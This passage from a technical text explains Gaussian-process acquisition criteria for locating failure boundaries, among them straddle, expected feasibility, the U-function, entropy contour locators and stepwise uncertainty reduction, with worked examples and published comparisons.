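A result exactly on the boundary scores $\epsilon^2$. The score decreases with distance from the boundary and is zero beyond a distance of $\epsilon$. $\alpha$ is usually set to 1.96, which Yang, Lin and Ranjan (2019) justify in *Global Fitting of the Response Surface via Estimating Multiple Contours* by the 95% interval of the normal distribution.

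The band has to shrink with $\sigma$. If its width were fixed, repeating a test whose margin was already known to be zero would earn the highest possible reward. With $\epsilon$ proportional to $\sigma$, the reward is zero at every tested input.

Let $\phi$ be the standard normal density and write $u = |\mu|/\sigma$, $z_1 = -u - \alpha$ and $z_2 = -u + \alpha$. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[I] = \sigma^2\Big\{(\alpha^2 - u^2)\big[\Phi(z_2) - \Phi(z_1)\big] + \big[z_2\phi(z_2) - z_1\phi(z_1) - \Phi(z_2) + \Phi(z_1)\big] + 2u\big[\phi(z_2) - \phi(z_1)\big]\Big\}.$$

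The derivation in the 2008 paper needs to be read with its published errata, which Yang and colleagues also point to. In *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016) explain that the first term favours uncertain inputs close to the predicted boundary, the last favours very uncertain inputs further away, and the middle one usually matters less. At B the three terms are 1.11, −0.34 and 0.49, so most of the score comes from closeness to the boundary. At C they are −0.17, −1.12 and 3.59, so the score comes entirely from the last term.

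Bingham and colleagues applied the criterion to simulated flows of hot gas and rock from the Colima volcano in Mexico. The inputs were the flow's volume and the friction angle at its base, and the boundary was a flow height of 1 m at a critical location. After 32 initial runs, the first term dominated, and the criterion chose an input near the predicted boundary where the standard error was relatively large.

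Bichon and colleagues had a different problem in mind. Structural engineers commonly approximated the failure boundary by a plane or a parabola at its most probable failure point. Such local methods can break down when the boundary is not smooth or has several such points, as *Overview of structural reliability analysis methods part III global reliability methods* explains. Their expected feasibility function replaces the squares in the reward with plain distances. A result earns $\epsilon - |g|$ if it falls within $\epsilon$ of zero and nothing otherwise, usually with $\epsilon = 2\sigma$. The average is

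$$\mathrm{EF} = \sigma\Big\{2\big[\Phi(2-u) - \Phi(-2-u)\big] + u\big[2\Phi(-u) - \Phi(2-u) - \Phi(-2-u)\big] - 2\phi(u) + \phi(2-u) + \phi(2+u)\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is 1.165 for A, 0.780 for B and 0.382 for C. Multiplying by $\sigma$ gives 0.058, 0.624 and 0.573. B therefore scores highest, but its lead over C is much narrower than under the straddle score.

These disagreements arise from the structure the formulas share, in which each score is a power of $\sigma$ multiplied by a function of $U$. The power is 0 for the U-function, 1 for straddle, $\sigma(1.96 - U)$, and expected feasibility, and 2 for expected improvement for contours, which therefore gives uncertainty the most weight. The next table shows how many times larger $\sigma$ must be for a candidate away from the predicted boundary to tie with one on it.

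| U of the candidate | U-function | Straddle | Expected feasibility | Expected improvement for contours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | never | never | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | never | never | 14.8 | 3.5 |

These rates affect which test is chosen in the braking example at 20 m/s, after the tests at 40 m and 60 m. Straddle picks a detection distance near 48 m, where it scores 21.0, compared with 19.2 at 100 m. Expected feasibility picks 100 m, as variance sampling does, and scores 18.3 there, compared with at most 14.1 between the two completed tests. Expected improvement for contours also picks 100 m, by a factor of more than two. A score that rewards margins near zero can therefore still select a test at the far end of the range.

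### Three scores with one ranking

The U-function, misclassification probability and verdict entropy all select A. For a noise-free Gaussian process, these three criteria always rank candidates identically.

The model's chance of failure at an input is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$. Where $\mu > 0$ it predicts a pass, so this is also the chance that it is wrong. Where $\mu < 0$ it predicts a failure and is wrong with the remaining probability, $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$. In both cases the probability of a wrong verdict is

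$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi(-U).$$

Because $\Phi$ is increasing, the candidate with the smallest $U$ has the largest misclassification probability, $\Phi(-U)$, which never exceeds one half. The entropy satisfies $h(p) = h(1-p)$, so the verdict entropy is $h(\Phi(-U))$. Since $h$ increases from 0 to 1 bit as its argument increases from 0 to one half, ranking the candidates by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by misclassification probability.

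Bryan and colleagues noted in 2005 that entropy and misclassification probability would choose the same experiments. The structural engineers' U-function came six years later, and ten years after that Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, proposed the entropy contour locator:

$$\mathrm{ECL}(x) = -\Phi(-U)\log\Phi(-U) - \Phi(U)\log\Phi(U).$$

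This is verdict entropy with a natural logarithm instead of base 2. Given the same model and list of candidates, the U-function and the entropy contour locator select the same tests in the same order.

The scores are no longer equivalent once they are combined with another quantity. Bryan and colleagues also tried multiplying them by the variance $\sigma^2$. In the three-candidate example, misclassification probability times variance selects B (0.068, against 0.051 for C), while entropy times variance selects C (0.35, against 0.31 for B).

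The equivalence can also fail when measurements are noisy. If noise with standard deviation $\tau$ affects each run, the entropy of the next observed verdict depends on $|\mu|/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$ instead of $U$. A candidate with $|\mu| = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ has $U = 2$ and ranks behind B. With noise of 1 m, its next observed verdict is almost equally likely to be a pass or a fail, and it moves ahead of B. The equivalence still holds if the entropy is computed for the sign of the underlying margin.

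### Ties along the predicted boundary

Ranking candidates by $U$, misclassification probability or verdict entropy gives every point on the predicted boundary the best possible score, provided $\sigma$ is positive there. On this boundary $\mu = 0$, so $U$ is at its minimum of 0, the misclassification probability is at its maximum of one half, and the verdict entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. A boundary point a centimetre from a completed test therefore gets the same score as one in a region where nobody has tested anything.

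Away from the predicted boundary, Cole and colleagues' score rises with $\sigma$ and so balances exploration against refinement, as they describe. On the boundary, $\sigma$ has no effect, so all candidates there tie. The other criteria avoid this tie. At $\mu = 0$, straddle equals $1.96\sigma$, expected feasibility equals $1.22\sigma$ and expected improvement for contours equals $2.93\sigma^2$, so each is equivalent to variance sampling among candidates on the predicted boundary.

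Every point on the predicted boundary ties for the highest score. With one input, the boundary is usually a few isolated points, so the tie is a minor nuisance. With two inputs it is a curve, and with six it is a five-dimensional surface. Which of the tied points gets tested then depends, in practice, on the list of candidates or on the numerical search for the maximum.

Echard and colleagues' method, AK-MCS, draws a large Monte Carlo sample from the operational distribution and considers only those inputs as candidates. According to the software guide *Principle of AK methods*, the program computes $U$ for each input in the sample and selects the one with the smallest value, rather than solving a continuous optimization problem.

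A random list hardly ever contains a point exactly on the predicted boundary, so ties disappear, and how they disappear is easy to work out. Suppose the predicted margin changes by $b$ metres per unit of distance as one crosses the boundary. Candidates with $U$ below some small value $c$ then lie in a strip that extends $c\sigma/b$ to each side. The more uncertain the model, the wider the strip. If the candidates are spread uniformly, the probability that the winner lies on a given stretch of boundary of length $L$ is proportional to

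$$\frac{L\,\sigma}{b}.$$

Suppose two stretches of the boundary have the same length and slope, but one has the $\sigma$ of candidate A and the other has that of candidate C. The strip around the second is 30 times as wide, so it contains the selected candidate about 97% of the time. Choosing from a random list therefore favors uncertain regions, even though the score itself does not. The size of the list does not affect this preference, as long as some candidates fall close to the boundary.

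When the candidates come from the operational distribution, its density multiplies this expression, so tests tend toward conditions that are common in use. This is suitable for estimating failure probability, but it leaves few candidates near a rare failure. In the braking example, a list of 1,000 contains about two candidates below the predicted boundary at 47 m. If the failure probability is one in a million, a list of a million contains about one failing input. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the Monte Carlo sample for this reason, targeting probabilities between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$.

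The random list can only spread tests along the boundary that the model already predicts. An undiscovered failure region has no predicted boundary, so its points are usually passed over for those on the known boundary, which tie at 1 bit. Bryan and colleagues saw this effect with a two-input function whose boundary was in several separate pieces, drawing 1,000 new random candidates before each test. To classify 99% of the input space correctly, straddle needed 106 tests on average and random selection needed 617. Entropy had not reached 99% after 10,000 tests. They explain that entropy keeps selecting points near the first boundary point it finds. With only 31 candidates per step, straddle needed 123 tests, so the size of the list barely affected it, while entropy still failed.

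### The search used by Cole and colleagues

Sixteen years later, Cole and colleagues got good results from the same score. They were after small failure regions, typically less than 0.1% of the input space, and wanted to avoid missing any. Their search for the next test has two stages:

1. Draw a small Latin hypercube of about ten candidates per input, so 20 for two inputs and 60 for six, and find the one with the highest entropy.
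2. From that candidate, climb to a nearby maximum with BFGS, a standard method that follows the slope of the score.

The first stage decides which part of the boundary to test, and the second only refines the position. The search draws a new hypercube at every step, so the starting points keep changing. Cole and colleagues regard the coarseness of the first stage as an advantage. A broad area of high entropy, typical where the model is uncertain, is more likely to contain one of the few candidates than a thin ridge along a well-tested boundary. The search can also escape a stretch where the model has become overconfident about a misplaced boundary.

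They compared the method with six others on three standard test functions and repeated every experiment 30 times. The failure region covered less than 1% of each function's input space.

| Function | Inputs | Initial tests | Total tests | Share of the space that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin-Hoo | 2 | 10 | 30 | about 1% |
| Ishigami | 3 | 30 | 200 | about 0.01% |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 60 | 500 | about 0.11% |

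The Ishigami function is a hard test because its failures lie in six separate regions, each occupying on average about one part in 60,000 of the space. Cole and colleagues measured sensitivity (the share of true failures that the final model identified) and the relative error in the estimated volume of the failure region.

On Branin-Hoo, all the methods ended with similar sensitivity, but the entropy contour locator was one of the two that improved fastest. On the Ishigami function, expected improvement for contours had a higher final sensitivity but a far larger volume error, presumably because it labelled too many safe inputs as failures. The entropy contour locator's advantage was clearest on Hartmann-6, where it combined high sensitivity with a volume error almost ten times smaller than its rivals'.

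It also chose the Hartmann-6 tests in 4.4 minutes of computing, compared with 59 to 66 minutes for the other pointwise criteria and 109 to 428 minutes for methods that integrate over the whole input space. A version that selected ten tests at a time took 0.8 minutes and was about as accurate.

These results support the whole procedure more than the score. Most of the rival criteria ran in different software and used a genetic algorithm to find their maxima, so the comparison changes the search as well as the formula. The rivals did not include the U-function, which would have ranked candidates identically. It is also unclear why entropy succeeded here after failing in 2005. Bryan and colleagues also tried 31 candidates, so a smaller list can't be the whole explanation. The two studies used different kernels and test functions, and only Cole and colleagues climbed from the best candidate to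 a maximum. The climb must have mattered a great deal on Hartmann-6, where on average only one in fifteen lists of 60 candidates contains any point inside the true failure region.

Cole and colleagues then used the models to estimate failure probabilities by importance sampling. They drew further tests from a distribution concentrated on the predicted failures and weighted each observed failure to correct for the concentration. Each estimate used 1,000 tests in total. The true probabilities were about 0.00019 for the Ishigami function and 0.00001 for Hartmann-6, so 1,000 purely random tests of Hartmann-6 would be expected to produce 0.01 failures. Models trained on evenly spread tests often predicted few failures or none, which led to estimates of zero. Models trained with the entropy contour locator gave estimates centred on the true values.

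Their real application was a simulation of an object striking the hard upper torso of a NASA spacesuit, which took 18 hours per run on ten processor cores. The inputs were the impact velocity and three coefficients that describe how the material softens as it is damaged, and the suit failed if the contact force exceeded 2,800 pounds. After 40 initial runs, the team chose 160 more in batches of ten, then ran 250 more for importance sampling. Compared with the same importance sampling based on 200 evenly spread runs, this gave a narrower confidence interval, and a larger share of the 250 runs failed. However, all the intervals overlapped, including one from plain random sampling. This was a single trial and the true answer was unknown, so it shows that the method is practical but not that its estimate was the most accurate.

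### What the guarantees promise

None of the scores so far comes with a proof that it will find the boundary. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos, Krause and colleagues (2013) gave such a proof for a close relative of straddle. One of their applications was using a sensor to find areas of a lake where algae had raised the chlorophyll level above a threshold.

The method works on a finite set $D$ of inputs and gives each one a confidence interval $\mu \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma$ after every measurement. It then keeps only the part that all the intervals so far have in common, $C_t(x)$. If one interval runs from −1 to 4 and the next from −2 to 3, the retained region runs from −1 to 3. With the boundary at zero, the score is the ambiguity

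$$a_t(x) = \min\{\max C_t(x),\; -\min C_t(x)\},$$

the distance by which the region extends past zero on its shorter side. In the example that is 1. If the method used only the latest interval and set $\sqrt{\beta_t} = 1.96$, the ambiguity would be the straddle score exactly.

The method permanently classifies an input as safe if the region's lower end is above $-\epsilon$, and as failing if the upper end is at or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the user chooses. It always tests the most ambiguous unclassified input next, and stops when none remain.

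Gotovos and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every verdict is then correct, except possibly at inputs whose true margin is within $\epsilon$ of zero. The argument has three steps. The choice

$$\beta_t = 2\log\left(\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}\right)$$

makes the intervals wide enough to contain the true margin at all inputs and all steps at once, with the stated probability. Next, the ambiguity of the chosen tests falls at least as fast as a multiple of $\sqrt{\beta_t\gamma_t/t}$, where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that any $t$ measurements could provide about the margins. Finally, any input without a verdict has an ambiguity of at least $\epsilon$, so once the largest ambiguity drops below $\epsilon$ the method has classified everything.

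For the squared exponential kernel and $d$ inputs, testing ends by the time $T/(\log T)^{d+2}$ reaches a constant divided by $\epsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by somewhat more than four. With six inputs, the logarithmic factor is about five million at $T = 1{,}000$, so the bound is of little use for a budget of a few hundred tests.

The proof also requires much wider intervals than people use. With 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is 5.0 at the first test and 6.6 at the hundredth. In the three-candidate example, any multiplier above 2.86 selects C, so the version with the guarantee explores far more than ordinary straddle.

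Because $\beta_t$ grows with the number of inputs, the theorem does not directly cover a continuous input space. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier methods often had to divide such a space into a grid first, and proposes a rule that needs no grid.

Randomised straddle also removes the growing multiplier, by drawing $\beta$ at random before each test from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It then picks the candidate with the largest $\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma - |\mu|$, counting negative scores as zero. The multiplier $\sqrt{\beta}$ averages 1.25 and exceeds 1.96 in about 15% of draws. The method would choose A 57% of the time, B 41% and C 2%.

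This distribution allows a short proof. The loss at an input is the size of its margin if the model's verdict is wrong, and zero if it is right. Averaged over the model's uncertainty, the loss is $\sigma\int_U^\infty \Phi(-s)\,ds$. The score at the same input, averaged over the random draw, is $\sigma\int_U^\infty e^{-s^2/2}\,ds$. Since $\Phi(-s)$ is never more than half of $e^{-s^2/2}$, the expected loss is at most half the expected score. The chosen test has the largest score, so its average score bounds the expected loss at every input. Its score is at most $\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$ at the chosen input, which falls on average as tests accumulate. Averaged over the first $t$ steps, the expected loss at any input is therefore at most a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma_t/t}$, however many candidates there are.

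This guarantee is weaker than the ambiguity rule's because it limits the average loss at each input separately and doesn't ensure that all the verdicts are likely to be right at once.

Both guarantees assume that the true margin is drawn from the Gaussian process model, with a known kernel and normally distributed measurement noise of known size. A simulated brake is one fixed system, and engineers have to estimate the kernel. A sudden jump in the output violates the assumption. Betti and colleagues note that with such a jump there may be no input at which the margin equals zero, even though the system switches from one behaviour to another.

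Bingham and colleagues give an example of how wrong an estimated model can be. They searched 533 possible sites in the Bay of Fundy for the one where a tidal turbine would produce the most power. After 20 simulations, the model predicted 123.5 MW at the next site with a standard error of 5.67 MW, but the simulator returned 159.7 MW, which was 6.4 standard errors above the prediction. The first 20 runs were all at sites where power varied slowly from place to place, so the model had underestimated the uncertainty near the peak. Even the conservative multiplier in the theorem of Gotovos and colleagues, about 5.6 for 533 inputs at the 21st test with $\delta = 0.05$, would have given an interval too narrow to contain the result.

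## Criteria that estimate what a new test would teach

Pointwise criteria score a test by how uncertain its own result is. But a test also changes the model's predictions at every correlated input, so a test with a fairly predictable result can still settle several uncertain results nearby. Look-ahead criteria include this effect in the score. *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) derives the best-known approach, stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR), for estimating failure probabilities.

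SUR needs a loss, a number that measures how uncertain the whole model still is. One natural choice is the expected share of inputs that the model classifies wrongly. This loss averages the misclassification probability, $e(y) = \Phi(-|\mu(y)|/\sigma(y))$, over a large sample $y_1, \dots, y_m$ from the operational distribution:

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e(y_j).$$

For each candidate test, the engineer calculates what $L$ would be on average once the result is in, and runs the candidate with the lowest average.

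### Predicting the model after the next test

Let $c(y,x)$ be the covariance that the current model gives to the margins at $y$ and $x$. Suppose a test at $x$ returns the margin $g$, with measurement noise of standard deviation $\tau$. If the kernel's settings stay fixed, the predictions at $y$ become

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(y) = \mu(y) + \frac{c(y,x)}{\sigma^2(x)+\tau^2}\,\big(g - \mu(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}(y) = \sigma^2(y) - \frac{c(y,x)^2}{\sigma^2(x)+\tau^2}.$$

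The second formula does not contain $g$, so the new standard deviation is known before the test. The new mean depends on how far the result is from the prediction. Since $g$ is normally distributed under the model, $\mu_{\text{new}}(y)$ is also normal, with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $|c(y,x)|/\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\tau^2}$.

In the braking example at 20 m/s, the margins at 45 m and 50 m have a correlation of 0.95 after the tests at 40 m and 60 m. A test at 50 m will therefore cut $\sigma$ at 45 m from 8.4 m to 2.7 m, whatever the result. The new $\mu$ at 45 m will rise by 0.68 m for every metre the result is above the predicted 4.0 m. Before the test, this new $\mu$ is a normal variable with mean −2.4 m and standard deviation 8.0 m. The chance of a wrong verdict at 45 m, averaged over these possible values, falls from 39% to about 10%.

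The full calculation repeats this for every pair of candidate and input:

1. For a candidate $x$, compute $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ at every input in the sample.
2. Pick a few representative results $g$, each with a weight that reflects its probability. Bect and colleagues used 12.
3. For each result, compute $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and the chance of a wrong verdict at every input, and average over the inputs.
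4. Take the weighted average over the results.
5. Do the same for all other candidates and run the one with the lowest expected loss.

If 30,000 inputs serve as both candidates and sample, each choice takes about 11 billion evaluations of $e$. Bect and colleagues therefore kept only the inputs with the highest chance of a wrong verdict. With 500 of them, each choice takes 3 million evaluations.

### A test in the middle of a suspected failure pocket

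Suppose the model of a system with two inputs predicts a small pocket of failures. The predicted margin at the centre is −1 m. Four points on the rim, to the north, east, south and west, lie exactly on the predicted boundary. The standard deviation is 1 m at all five points. The centre's margin has a correlation of 0.80 with the margin at each rim point. Neighbouring rim points have a correlation of 0.64 and opposite ones 0.41, as a squared exponential kernel gives at this spacing.

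The U-function, straddle, expected feasibility and expected improvement for contours all pick a rim point, because $\sigma$ is the same everywhere and the predicted mean is closer to zero at the rim. The table shows the current chance of a wrong verdict at each point and the expected chance after a noise-free test.

| Input | Now | After testing the centre | After testing the north point |
|---|---|---|---|
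| Centre | 0.159 | 0 | 0.115 |
| North | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0 |
| East | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0.279 |
| West | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0.279 |
| South | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0.366 |
| Average | 0.432 | 0.164 | 0.208 |

The rim values come from the formula $\arccos(|\rho|)/\pi$. It gives the expected chance of a wrong verdict, after the test, for an input that lies on the predicted boundary and whose margin has correlation $\rho$ with the tested input's margin.

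SUR picks the centre, even though the model already gave the verdict there a probability of 84%, because the size of the margin measured there shifts the model's estimates all the way round the rim. A test at the north point would give little information about the south.

### From the best possible plan to a usable criterion

Bect and colleagues started from the plan that would minimise the expected squared error of the final estimate of the failure probability for a fixed budget. In principle, a tester can find this plan by working backwards, first working out how to choose the last test given everything before it, then the second-to-last test assuming the last will be chosen well, and so on. But the plan has to cover every possible history of inputs and results. For a system with two inputs, a history of 20 tests consists of 60 numbers, two inputs and one result per test, and the calculation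 is impractical beyond a few steps. SUR avoids it by choosing each test as if it were the last.

Even for a single step, Bect and colleagues found no closed formula for the expected squared error, so they minimised an upper bound on it. The error in the failure probability is the average of the errors in the verdicts over all inputs. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the expected squared error is at most the expected share of wrong verdicts, $L$. A tighter bound is the square of the average of $\sqrt{e(y)}$, where $e(y)$ is the probability that the verdict on input $y$ is wrong.

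Both bounds apply when the engineer estimates the failure probability by counting predicted failures. The engineer can instead average the model's chance of failure over all inputs. This average has the smallest expected squared error if the model is right, and its bounds contain $e(1-e)$ in place of $e$. Early in a run, the two estimates can differ widely. In the braking example, counting gives 0.0019 and averaging gives about 0.13, because the model assigns a roughly one-in-six chance of failure to untested distances.

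The bounds don't account for errors that cancel. If a model misclassifies 1% of inputs as failures and another 1% as safe, its estimate of the failure probability is exactly right, even though 2% of its classifications are wrong. SUR would keep choosing tests to reduce those errors. The extra tests are wasteful if only the probability matters, but useful to an engineer who also wants to know where the system fails.

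### Other losses

Changing the loss gives a different criterion, and the loss can be any measure of remaining uncertainty, including uncertainty about a vehicle's accident rate.

Picheny and colleagues published the targeted integrated mean squared error in 2010. It minimises the average variance after the test, with a weight that is large where the margin is probably near zero:

$$\int \sigma^2_{\text{new}}(y)\,W(y)\,p(y)\,dy, \qquad W(y) = \frac{1}{s(y)\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu(y)^2}{2s(y)^2}\right), \qquad s^2(y) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2(y).$$

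Here $p$ is the operational density. The criterion doesn't require averaging over possible results, because the weight comes from the current model and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ does not depend on the new test's result. The user sets $\sigma_\varepsilon$, which controls the width of the window around the boundary. If the window is very wide, the weight is nearly constant, and the criterion spreads tests over the whole space much as a rule based on variance alone would.

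CLoVER, which Marques and colleagues introduced in 2018, minimises the entropy of the model's classifications, summed over the input space. It classifies each input's margin as more than $\epsilon$ below zero, within $\epsilon$ of zero, or more than $\epsilon$ above zero. With their setting of $\epsilon = 2\sigma$, an input on the predicted boundary has an entropy of only 0.31 bits, because the model assigns 95% probability to the middle class. The entropy reaches 1 bit where the predicted margin is two standard deviations from zero. This setting therefore favours tests away from the predicted boundary.

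Expected integrated error reduction ranks candidate tests by how much each is expected to reduce the model's error over the whole space. Moran and Morato group it with SUR.

### How many tests looking ahead saves

Bect and colleagues compared these methods on a standard problem from structural reliability, a system with two inputs that fails if any of its four components fails. Its failure probability is about 0.4%. Each run began with 10 tests chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, and the target was the failure rate that testing all 30,000 inputs in a random sample would give. The table shows how many further tests each criterion needed, on average over 100 runs, before its estimate stayed within a given distance of that target.

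| Criterion | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUR, tighter bound | 16.1 | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| SUR, share of wrong verdicts | 18.2 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| Targeted error, narrow window | 16.6 | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| Targeted error, wide window | 21.7 | 52.4 | 79.5 |
| Expected improvement for contours | 17.0 | 27.1 | 36.8 |
| Expected feasibility | 18.9 | 28.3 | 37.7 |
| Misclassification probability | 21.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |

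Looking ahead reduced the number of tests needed for a rough estimate by up to five, but made almost no difference for a precise one. The width of the window mattered much more, and with the wide window, 17% of runs had still not come within 1% after 200 tests. Keeping only 10 inputs in the SUR calculation instead of 500 delayed the rough estimate by about three tests and did not delay the precise one.

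They also drew 4,000 random functions from a Gaussian process, with one, two or three inputs, and set the threshold so that 2% of inputs failed. SUR with the tighter bound had the lowest error throughout, and the targeted error with a narrow window came close. Pointwise criteria did worse than both, but far better than an evenly spread design. These conditions were ideal for a look-ahead criterion because the model used the same kernel that generated the functions.

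### Misclassification risk in aircraft flutter

Flutter is a wing oscillation that grows until it can cause damage. In *Adaptive Gaussian process surrogate models for efficient uncertainty quantification of flutter boundary*, Lu, Fereidooni and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability of flutter at every combination of airspeed and Mach number, given uncertainty about properties such as the wing's stiffness. They started from the squared error in this probability, summed over all flight conditions, and bounded it by the expected misclassification, which again led to SUR.

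They then simplified the criterion in two steps. The first drops the average over the input space, leaving the expected improvement at the candidate itself, which they call gradient SUR. The second also drops the look-ahead, leaving the misclassification probability, which the U-function is based on. Using entropy instead of misclassification probability gives a parallel series of criteria.

| Loss | Looks ahead over all inputs | Looks ahead at the candidate only | No look-ahead |
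|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | SUR | gradient SUR | misclassification probability |
| Entropy | CLoVER | gradient entropy reduction | entropy contour locator |

The familiar pointwise scores can be derived as low-compute approximations to a criterion that bounds the error in the estimated failure probability. This derivation does not cover straddle.

For a noise-free simulation, the middle and right-hand entries for misclassification are the same criterion. A test at $x$ reduces the chance of misclassifying $x$ to zero, so the improvement there equals the current misclassification probability. The two criteria differ once the model includes a noise term, as Lu and colleagues' model did. The improvement on the predicted boundary is then $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, with $\rho = \sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. This grows with $\sigma$, so even a small noise term breaks the tie between points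 on the boundary and ranks the more uncertain ones higher.

Lu and colleagues compared the criteria on three problems, with 40 runs of each. Gradient entropy reduction and the entropy contour locator were the most accurate at the end of the budget on the six-input Hartmann function and a four-input textbook wing model, although the differences were small. SUR and CLoVER did best on the third problem, a five-input simulation of airflow around a wing section. After 250 tests, their median relative error was a little over 0.001, and every look-ahead criterion was below 0.01. The pointwise criteria had the highest errors. For comparison, a polynomial surrogate fitted to 3,027 runs had an error of nearly 0.1.

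Two features of the set-up limit the comparison. First, each airflow simulation took about 10,000 seconds, so a Gaussian process fitted to 2,161 runs replaced the simulator. A system that is itself a Gaussian process suits all these methods. Second, to save time, SUR and CLoVER scored only the 100 candidates, out of 1,000, with the highest misclassification probability. This pointwise filter had already removed most of the tests that the two methods might otherwise have chosen by looking ahead.

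### When tests report only pass or fail

A pass-or-fail result breaks the update formulas above, because the model is no longer exactly Gaussian after it. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, found a way round this. A look-ahead criterion needs only the chance that $y$ is in the failure region after each possible result at $x$. By Bayes' rule,

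$$P(y \text{ in failure region} \mid \text{test at } x \text{ fails}) = \frac{P(y \text{ in failure region and test at } x \text{ fails})}{P(\text{test at } x \text{ fails})}.$$

If a Gaussian process models a hidden score, the numerator is a probability for two correlated normal variables, which standard software computes quickly. The calculation for a pass works the same way. Because a test has only two possible results, the average over results has two terms.

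The best test can change when the results don't include the margin. If tests in the failure pocket return only pass or fail, testing the centre leaves an expected 28% of verdicts wrong and testing the north point leaves 22%, so SUR selects the north point, on the rim. Testing the centre is now less informative because the model already predicted a failure there, and the engineer no longer learns whether the margin was −0.2 m or −3 m.

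Letham and colleagues study human perception, where a test shows someone a faint stimulus and records whether they detect it. They compared three look-ahead criteria, which estimate how a test would change predictions across the whole space. The first minimises misclassification, the second minimises entropy, and the third picks the test expected to change the estimated size of the region most. They also included straddle, versions of the first two criteria that estimate the change only at the candidate point, and quasi-random sampling, which spreads tests evenly without using the results. They ran each method 280 times.

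Every criterion beat quasi-random sampling on problems with two inputs, and straddle was among the best. With eight inputs, straddle and both candidate-only criteria did no better than quasi-random sampling. The entropy and volume criteria that covered the whole space were the most reliable across all problems. The same pattern held on a model of real vision data, built from one author's 1,000 responses to images that varied in eight properties.

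The candidate-only criteria failed because they kept testing the edges of the input space. On a six-input problem, 99% of the tests chosen by the candidate-only entropy criterion were near an edge, compared with 80% for its whole-space version, 55% for the volume criterion and 47% for quasi-random sampling. Like variance sampling, these criteria favor the edges because uncertainty is high there, even though a test at an edge reveals a lot about that point and little about anything else. When a test returns a margin, one result is enough to resolve the uncertainty at that point, and the search moves on. In the perception tasks, however, participants who guess are right half the time, so one answer reduces the uncertainty very little. At the target of 75% correct, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the chance of a correct answer ranges only from 0.5 to 1.

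### Does looking ahead settle the trade-off?

SUR values each test by how much it should reduce the loss, wherever the test lies. It still trades exploration against refinement, but the balance depends on the loss, the weights and the model instead of a constant like straddle's 1.96.

In the braking example, SUR's choice of test depends on how the distances are weighted. If all distances from 40 m to 100 m count equally, a test at 50 m reduces the expected share of wrong verdicts more than twice as much as one at 80 m, so SUR refines the known boundary. If the distances are instead weighted by how often they occur in use, which is mostly around 76 m, the expected share of wrong verdicts is about 13%, and only half a percentage point of that lies between the two completed tests. A test at 50 m can remove at most that half point, whereas a test at 76 m removes about five points. SUR therefore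 explores at 76 m, where the car actually stops with 31 m to spare.

That is a sensible choice when failures in common conditions are still plausible under the model. But it depends on the average margin of 20 m that the engineer assumed at the start. With an assumed average of 60 m, failure at 100 m has almost no probability under the model, so a test there has almost no value for SUR. If a radar fault causes crashes there, looking ahead does not help to find it, because the calculation includes only results that are likely under the model. Bect and colleagues point out that their criteria also treat the estimated kernel settings as certain, although these estimates may be poor when the tests cluster around one target region.

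Looking only one test ahead can also undervalue a test that needs repeating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe in fog. If it is unsafe, 90% of runs in fog end in a crash, and if it is safe, 15% do. One crash raises the probability that it is unsafe to 40%, and a second raises it to 80%. After a single run, the best verdict is "safe" whether or not the system crashes, so the expected chance of a wrong verdict stays at 10%. SUR with the misclassification loss therefore gives this test a value of zero, although two runs would cut the expected chance of a wrong verdict to 3.9%. An entropy loss gives the first run a positive value, because the run should reduce the entropy from 0.47 to 0.30 bits.

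This may explain why Letham and colleagues' whole-space misclassification criterion performed unevenly in their experiments and seemed to explore too little with eight inputs, while the entropy criterion did well. An approximate version of the misclassification criterion mostly beat the exact one, which is hard to explain if the exact calculation already strikes the right balance.

Computing time is the least serious objection when tests are slow. In the flutter study, SUR took about a hundred times as long as the pointwise criteria to choose 100 tests, but still only two and a half minutes.

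### Consistency

Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016) proved in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments* that SUR converges when its loss is the average of $e(1-e)$ over the input space. With probability one, both the loss and the share of wrongly classified inputs fall to zero as the number of tests grows. This needed proof because SUR is greedy, so it could in principle never learn the true boundary.

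The proof uses the fact that a test can never increase the expected loss. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so the expected reductions from all the tests add up to a finite total and must shrink towards zero. SUR always picks the test with the largest expected reduction, so the expected reduction from every other possible test must shrink towards zero too. For this loss, that is possible only if no uncertainty remains in the limit. The result also holds if each chosen test is only nearly optimal, as long as the gap between its expected reduction and the largest possible one shrinks to zero.

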